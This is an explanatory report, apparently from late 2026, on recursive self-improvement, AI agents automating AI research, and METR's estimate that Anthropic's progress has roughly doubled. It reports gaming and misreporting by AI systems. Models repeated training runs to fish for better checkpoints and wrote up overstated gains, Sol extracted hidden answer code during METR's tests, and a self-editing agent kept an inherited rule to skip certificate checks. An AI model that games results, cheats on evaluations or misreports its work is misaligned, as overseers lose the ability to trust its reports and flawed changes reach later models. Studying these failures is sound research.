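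Zhu and colleagues tested it on the files of a fictional law firm. One question asked for the latest signed deal with a no-shop clause, which stops a seller from negotiating with other buyers. Before learning, the agent accepted only clauses with that heading and chose the wrong deal. Afterward, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation" and found the right deal.

On 100 held-out tasks, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. The 55% score came from the second of five rounds, and the 46% score from the first. With the first model, the version from round one scored higher than the round-two version on the training tasks but only 48% on the held-out ones, so choosing by training score would have given a smaller gain.

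Recursa's memory includes notes on how to learn, such as which ways of dividing up the work caused conflicting edits. These notes are meant to make the system better at improving itself, but Zhu and colleagues do not test whether they improved later learning.

### What checking costs

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) counts the tokens that agents use to improve themselves as well as those they use on tasks. It tests three self-improvement methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, but not the Darwin Gödel Machine. All three keep the weights fixed. Checking took 75%, 78% and 94% of the tokens the three methods used for self-improvement, mostly because each update meant running several versions of the agent on old tasks. In one test, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to recheck versions it already had and 182 million to do the actual work.

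They also tried a much simpler method, in which the agent keeps one short note and revises it after failures, without testing the revision. The table gives the results with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 command-line tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens, including improvement (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 |
| One short note | 78.7% | 215 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 763 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 606 |
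| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 899 |

The note beat Meta-Harness by a single task, and the study ran the tasks in only one order. But the note matched or beat all three methods in each of four settings, using about two-thirds fewer tokens on average. The study did not test whether the elaborate methods could skip some of their checks without losing accuracy.

Even expensive tests can be too noisy to show whether a change helped. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, luck alone typically moves its score by about five percentage points, enough to hide many real improvements. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, across seven methods, selecting changes by score was no better than random at separating helpful changes from harmful ones, so errors accumulated. Testing on more tasks would reduce the noise but cost more.

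### A better agent, a better improver and a loop that sustains itself

Reports of recursive self-improvement often run together three claims that need different tests.

An evolved agent is better than the original if it solves more new tasks for the same money. The comparison should let the original make repeated attempts, because the gain from repetition can be mistaken for better design. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 66% of the time. An evolved agent that makes three attempts internally and can recognise the right answer may therefore beat the original's single attempt without any other improvement.

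Repeated attempts sometimes work as well as evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple sampling matched or beat the evolutionary method ShinkaEvolve on most of the mathematical problems tested. But *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that an evolved hacking agent did 13.6% better than its starting agent did with 16 attempts. Increasing the starting agent's attempts from four to 16 had improved its results by only 1.4%. The AIDE² comparison also accounts fairly well for repeated attempts, because the original and evolved agents could each keep trying until they had spent the same budget.

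**A better improver** produces better successors than the original agent would. To test this fairly, researchers can give both agents the same code to edit, the same records and the same budget, then compare their successors on new tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends paired comparisons of this kind, with a separate account of total cost.

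The evidence so far suggests that letting improved agents take over as the improver has a small effect. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the original agent as improver lowered the final score by 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed a larger difference, but spending was unequal between the runs compared, and AIDE²'s ignition test showed no clear difference. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to select directly for agents that are good improvers. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, instead of by the agent's own score.

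**A self-sustaining loop** requires each version to produce a successor that is better at making improvements, without the gains dying away. If the first round gained 10 points and each later round gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 points. To test for such a loop, researchers would put each new version in charge of the next round, keep spending per round constant, and add no new ideas of their own. Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so the cost of reaching a fixed result would be a better measure over many rounds.

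None of these systems has passed that test. ELITE's largest run of gains came from its first update, and Recursa's best reported versions came from the first two rounds. AIDE² accepted its first two rewrites within six steps but took 38 steps to accept its last two, although its improver never changed.

### The five questions

None of the four systems changes its model's weights, unlike the models that edit themselves.

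| Question | Darwin Gödel Machine | ELITE | AIDE² | Recursa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | The researchers, through coding benchmarks | The researchers, who ask for a better coding agent | The researchers, through research tasks and a score | The researchers, through legal tasks |
| Who supplies the data? | The researchers supply tasks; the agents produce records of their attempts | The agent's own code; no tasks | The researchers supply tasks; the agents produce solutions | The researchers supply files and tasks; the model writes extra practice tasks |
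| Who decides when an update happens? | The researchers' program | The researchers' program | The researchers' program | The model, within a budget |
| Who tests the result before use? | Software, on coding tasks | Software, which checks only that the agent runs | Software, on hidden data | The model, on training tasks; then the researchers |
| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | Probably, though at higher cost | Not tested | No clear difference | Not tested |

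### Frozen weights, changing abilities

The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled a frozen model's SWE-bench score. A developer that tests a model with a simple scaffold may therefore underestimate what the same weights can do a few weeks later, once someone has improved the scaffold. ELITE's $8 run suggests that such improvements need not be expensive.

Harmful changes can also last. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. Some test tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority had vouched for, so the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A person could have deleted the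 instruction because it was in text rather than weights, but the benchmark scores did not reveal the problem.

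## Tests of whether AI can do AI research unaided

Rewriting an agent's software doesn't change the model inside it. Building a better model usually requires better training methods. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could find such a method on its own.

### An attempt to reinvent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a language model after pretraining that beat a strong existing method. Each model had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and try again until it succeeded or gave up. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised chip for about four months, and no internet access.

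Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither model had seen the paper. Epoch measured how much of SDPO's gain over the existing method each new method achieved. For example, if the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 53.5 would have achieved 35% of SDPO's gain.

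Sol achieved 35% on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the rules, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to, so it is weak evidence of invention. Owen's longer report of the same title puts Claude Fable 5 at 2%, close to no improvement.

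The comparison is harsh in that SDPO is a published success, which many human research projects never produce. An experienced researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of it. Epoch has reported on only one human invention so far and plans to repeat the test with others.

### Write-ups that claimed too much

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. Reporting only the best run can make a useless method look useful, as can choosing the best of SELFWRITE's eight edits.

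Both models recognised this and did it anyway, according to their own records. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the weights), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention repeated runs. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length, although these had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work behind them.

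Owen and Bye cannot tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, people had to check every result, which takes up some of the time that automating research is supposed to save. A laboratory that trusted the write-ups could have built a useless change into its next model.

METR (2026) had a related problem in June, when it tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's score depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts, so no single estimate of its ability was very informative.

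### Newer models that may have known the answer

Epoch also tested newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released before it finished its write-up, and GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score of all. But the newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra built its method from a partial copy of SDPO and searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", though it did not mention SDPO as a source. Owen and Bye therefore attribute most of Astra's score to memory.

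Astra may also have been a better researcher than Sol, but this test cannot separate the two explanations. Doing so would require a test based on a human invention newer than Astra's training data. Any such test would soon become outdated, because later models' training data will include descriptions of the invention.

The newer results are more informative about carrying out an idea. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate trial, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, even though they no longer had to think of the method. Owen and Bye conclude that both ideas and execution are still bottlenecks.

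### Open questions from unpublished papers

Using a question from an unpublished paper avoids the problem of memorised answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and each paper's authors then graded the agent's work.

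The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. This experiment is the basis for Salvaggio's doubts about how well agents choose what to investigate.

Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because they consider other tests inadequate. Tasks that software can score leave out open-ended research. Conference reviewers can judge open-ended work, but they have too much to review, and their verdicts vary a lot by chance. A paper's authors know the question far better, including which easy answers turn out to be wrong. But they might undervalue an approach that differs from their own, which would make the agents look worse than they are. The test also overstates the agents' ability in one respect, because they are given a question that experienced researchers have already judged worth asking. Two papers are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

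Agents occasionally succeed at this kind of work. In *ResearchGym*, a benchmark from February 2026, an agent beat the published solution to a problem from a highlighted paper at ICML, another leading conference, but in only one run. More often, agents were impatient, managed their time badly or were overconfident in weak hypotheses. One success in many attempts is still valuable if a laboratory can recognise it quickly. If experts need days to read each attempt, reviewing the failures may take more work than the success is worth.

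### The share of research tasks that agents complete at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal figures are more favourable. In September 2026 the company said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

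OpenAI published new figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents worked without human intervention to complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

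Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of delegated tasks to three-fifths, with coding making up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% even though the agents haven't improved. Conversely, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work of the same length, the success rate will understate the improvement.

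Judging success adds more uncertainty. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out those that remained uncertain. For example, if 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 25 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 58%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 75%.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so fewer than half of those successes were unaided. An AI research intern that needs occasional help can be very useful, but it could not run an improvement loop alone.

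Researchers find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using leading agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, so the answer is better evidence of enthusiasm than of output. There is also some practical evidence that the agents help, since several teams that held sessions to help colleagues fix broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

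### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's experiments provide stronger evidence that agents can produce new methods as well as complete assigned tasks. In August 2026 the company asked agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, in small open models. The agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, proposed training methods, tested them and used the results to choose what to try next.

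The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap they were targeting, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison involved 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their results.

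Anthropic also checked whether the methods had merely exploited the benchmarks. The best ones still worked on separate alignment tests, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. For example, if the agents developed a method on a model with 7 billion weights, Anthropic might have tested it on one with 33 billion, which is still far smaller than a leading model.

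Eight hours is not much time for research, so the result does not show that agents would beat a human team given months. But people cannot easily work as long or as cheaply as the agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

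In that study, a method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the performance achieved by training on correct answers. A score of 1 means closing the whole gap, and the agents reached 0.97. If the two performances were 60% and 80%, a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%. Wen and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

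These results are encouraging for safety because they suggest that AI could speed up work on safeguards as well as capabilities. But they depend on someone having already described and measured the failure. An agent can try to improve scores on existing deception benchmarks, but it would have no benchmark for a self-set goal that nobody has noticed.

### Why the results differ

Agents do best when they can find out quickly whether an idea worked. Anthropic's agents received a score for every method they tried, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer. The authors judged their work only at the end.

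Clear scoring is not enough by itself, because Epoch's task had it too. Epoch asked for an improvement on an already strong method and compared the result with a published invention. Anthropic's agents worked on known faults in small models, where there may have been more room for improvement, and competed with people who had a single working day. Epoch's agents might have looked much better if compared with what 28 people could invent in eight hours, and Anthropic's might have looked worse if compared with the best published method for each fault.

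The length of a project also matters, because errors accumulate. Suppose a project has ten tasks that must all succeed, and an agent has an independent 46% chance of succeeding at each. It will complete the project about once in 2,400 attempts. If it can recognise a failure and try each task up to three times, its chance of completing the project rises to 18%. Reliable checking therefore helps more on long projects than on short ones. An agent that misleads itself about its results, as Fable 5 and Sol may have done, loses much of this benefit.

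The last difference is between engineering and choosing what to do. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Results since then mostly fit that prediction, although Anthropic's agents show that coming up with ideas can also be automated when testing them takes few resources.

### Research judgement as a bottleneck

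Research judgement means deciding which questions are worth asking, which results to believe and when to abandon an approach. It becomes more important as ideas become easier to generate. Suppose agents propose 200 ideas a month, of which ten are good, and a laboratory has enough computing power to test 20 of them in large experiments each month. If it chose at random, it would test one good idea a month on average. Doubling the number of proposals would not raise that average if the same share were good. Someone who could discard half of the bad ideas without losing any good ones would nearly double the number of good ideas tested.

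In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues expanded METR's tests to include tasks that need judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on work that software can check, but did worse where success is harder to define. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

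AI's failure to design useful evaluations matters for safety as well as speed. Recursive self-improvement requires testing each new system, and if AI cannot write good tests, people have to. That keeps people involved, but testing could fall behind if everything else became faster.

One likely cause of the gap is that reinforcement learning works best on answers that software can check quickly. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then the result depends partly on luck and on how well people carried out the work, so such choices provide few examples to learn from.

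The gap may not last. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

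Judgement also matters less when a laboratory can run enough experiments to replace it. A laboratory that can test all 200 ideas on small models does not need to guess which ten are good, as long as success on a small model predicts success on a large one.

### Which steps of the loop the tests cover

Epoch AI divides the research work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than 60 tasks. The table uses those categories to compare what agents did in these studies with what people still did themselves.

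| Part of the work | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what to try next within a project | Set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system |
| Design | Propose training methods and plan experiments | Choose the problem and usually the measure of success |
| Build | Write most of the experimental code | Help with harder work, such as the code that runs finished models |
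| Run | Start experiments and watch training runs | Allocate computing and control the largest runs |
| Analyse | Compare results and adjust the method | Look for chance gains, cheating and misleading comparisons |
| Communicate | Write up the results | Check the claims and decide which to act on |

Agents now do some work in every row, but no test covered all six rows at the scale of a leading model. Epoch's test came closest to a complete research project, but people chose the problem and checked the answer. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote for researchers between January and August 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government explainer from November, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

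A company could let agents make these remaining decisions before they were good at it, perhaps because checking had become too slow or a rival had already done the same. The loop would then run without people, though it might waste a lot of computing power on bad ideas and build false results into later models.

### The five questions

| Question | Epoch's agents | OpenAI's research agents | Anthropic's alignment agents |
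|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | Epoch, which asks for a better training method | OpenAI's researchers, who set priorities and delegate tasks | Anthropic, which chooses the ten failures |
| Who supplies the data? | Epoch supplies the starting code; the agents produce experimental results | OpenAI's staff, increasingly with agents' help | Anthropic supplies the benchmarks; the agents produce experimental results |
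| Who decides when an update happens? | The agents start experiments within a fixed budget | Agents help with training runs; people decide what to scale up or release | The agents, during their experiments |
| Who tests the result before use? | Epoch, which found that the agents had overstated their gains | OpenAI, with agents doing some of the work | Anthropic, on separate tests and larger models |
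| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | Not tested | Probably, since agents help build the models that later agents run on | Not tested; the methods make models safer, not better at research |

Only OpenAI's agents were contributing to the models that would replace them. Their success rates do not measure how much the agents speed up the company's AI development, because an hour saved on one task may only lengthen the wait for computing power or for someone to review the work.

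## How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes most of the increase to AI's help in building them. This is not yet a self-sustaining loop, however, because Anthropic was also adding people and chips.

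### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, which outsiders seldom see.

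METR still depended largely on what Anthropic supplied. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

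### From 15 points a year to 29

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models released years apart even after the newer ones have solved the older tests. A METR chart reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, shows the scores of Anthropic's models rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, roughly double the earlier rate.

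| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers chance variation under one method. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of method, including how METR estimates the difficulty of each test. At the bottom of that range, progress would have barely accelerated, from 15 points a year to 16.5.

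Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them with those developers' models would understate its progress.

A single large jump could also look like a steeper trend. During the period that METR studied, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model than its earlier Opus line. The forum user dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. Training one larger model could produce such a jump without any help from AIs doing research.

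The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with Mythos being a one-off jump. He thinks the scores of the newer internal models rule this out, because progress continued at the faster pace afterwards. His position is closer to dprkay's than it looks, since dprkay also sees an acceleration, only a smaller one. Results from a few more models would help to decide between them.

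### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which is a share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

METR presents the figure as a guess with substantial uncertainty. It thinks other causes probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

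If AI has almost doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the total.
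2. Efficiency gains come from researchers' work and from the computing power that runs their experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed keeps rising.

Cotra allows for a smaller speed-up at the first step and estimates that researchers did four to nine times as much work at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times by now. A tenfold gain would be like giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from the company's internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's current estimate.

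The second step is the weak point. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. If Anthropic had also tripled this computing power, Cotra's example would have required three times as much work instead of nine times.

Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by 46%, while doubling both would double it. Counting the extra research compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's confidence about *training* compute does not resolve this objection, because most research compute goes on experiments rather than on training the final model. Chips bought from outside do not count towards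 a loop that is meant to run without new resources, although AI arguably deserves some credit for them if it made them worth buying.

Evidence from before the assessment was weaker. Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implied that individual researchers' productivity had more than doubled.

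Staff had also estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if this were true, the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's result is therefore well above what some informed outsiders expected.

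### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help competitors move faster.

The redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasons for dismissing training compute as the cause and for crediting AI with about 80%, or its analysis of possible bottlenecks, although readers can still see the index scores and redraw the trend, as dprkay did. Full publication might not settle these questions, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

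In the public version of an earlier report, from August, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but the redacted version left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

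### When faster research sustains itself

A laboratory can work at twice its old speed while the feedback from AI is too weak to keep that speed rising. Research will keep speeding up only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, even as ideas get harder to find.

Let S stand for the level of AI software, for example how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to:

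S^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much faster software improves when research effort increases, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software advances. If their ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1, better software more than makes up for the added difficulty, and growth speeds up. If r is below 1, growth slows down, even though AI does all the work and keeps improving.

The table assumes that β = 1 and that the first doubling of S takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β).

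| λ | r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |

The rows look much alike after the first year, so an observer who saw only that software had doubled in 12 months could not tell which row applied. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so the formula would give infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. Something, such as a physical limit or a shortage of chips, would have to slow progress before then.

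Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their model because it has several meanings. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep progress speeding up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, as the row with r = 0.8 shows. METR's result does not establish it either, because Anthropic's outside inputs were not constant.

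### Estimates of r and the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and that research effort, which combines people and computing power, did too. This gives r ≈ 1, which is on the boundary.

The simple formula assumes that research effort rises in step with software, but people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also account for how much better software raises a model's capability and how much a more capable model adds to research effort. In their data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. If r is 1, those points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain its pace, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude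 Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Past gains seem to have been smaller than the threshold requires. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If that figure is right, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

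At 9% per point, with λ and β both at 1 and no growth in staff or computing power, if the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 16 and 22 months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they say it appears to be getting stronger.

The conclusion is fragile because it depends on the estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The paper collects several such estimates, and the table shows how the answer changes between them when the paper's other numbers stay fixed.

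| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining in general) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But that estimate comes from 2026, when research effort was probably growing faster too, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would make the 9% too high as well.

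Anthropic staff now report a 12-fold gain, but this does not settle the question. The internal models behind it are presumably well ahead of Opus 4.8, so the extra gain has to be spread over more points.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable models add research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable models. METR's assessment led him to raise his estimate for the first stage considerably, because a moderate increase in the index seems to have brought a large increase in labour. His view of the third stage changed only a little, and it depends on how much of the faster progress came from something other than extra effort, such as reinforcement learning making progress easier. He changed his mind least about the second stage, where computing power could be a bottleneck.

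### Whether computing power stops the loop

Researchers disagree about what happens when labour becomes plentiful but chips remain scarce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, frames this as a question of whether research labour can substitute for compute. If clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments, a growing AI workforce can keep progress accelerating on the same chips, but if every idea eventually needs a large experiment, the extra researchers will have to wait for compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer the answer from how companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

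Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

Davidson argues that the assessment rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks, because Anthropic roughly doubled its pace through extra labour without running short of compute. This argument is much weaker if Tadepalli is right that the company expanded its research compute at the same time. Anthropic would then have avoided the bottleneck by buying more chips, and its faster pace would be weak evidence of what would happen without more chips. Davidson thinks compute could still become a constraint somewhat later.

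People could also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates the most research capacity a laboratory could have if it had unlimited computing power but still needed people for some tasks. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, this limit is the human staff's capacity divided by (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At σ = 0, extra work on one task does not make up for the other at all.

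| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times the human staff | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The limit remains until automation is complete, but it soon becomes too high to be very reassuring. A laboratory where people do only a tenth of the tasks could have the research capacity of ten or a hundred laboratories.

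Cunningham and colleagues describe two other ways an acceleration could fade. AI may help with only some kinds of improvement, and those may run out. For instance, code that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. While the laboratory lacks the compute for such runs, AI researchers might discover these algorithms without being able to use them, or might not look for them. In both cases progress would come in a spurt and then slow down.

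More chips can also be part of a wider loop. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the computing power and data needed to produce even better models. This loop already exists at AI companies, but it is slower because factories and data centres take time to build. It also meets political resistance. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

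In a July note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham reviewed possible bottlenecks in data, training, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The November assessment likewise found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, but the supporting analysis is redacted.

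### The five questions

In this case the "system" is the whole laboratory.

| Question | Anthropic's research operation |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | Anthropic's staff, who set the research goals |
| Who supplies the data? | Anthropic's staff, with Claude writing code and running experiments |
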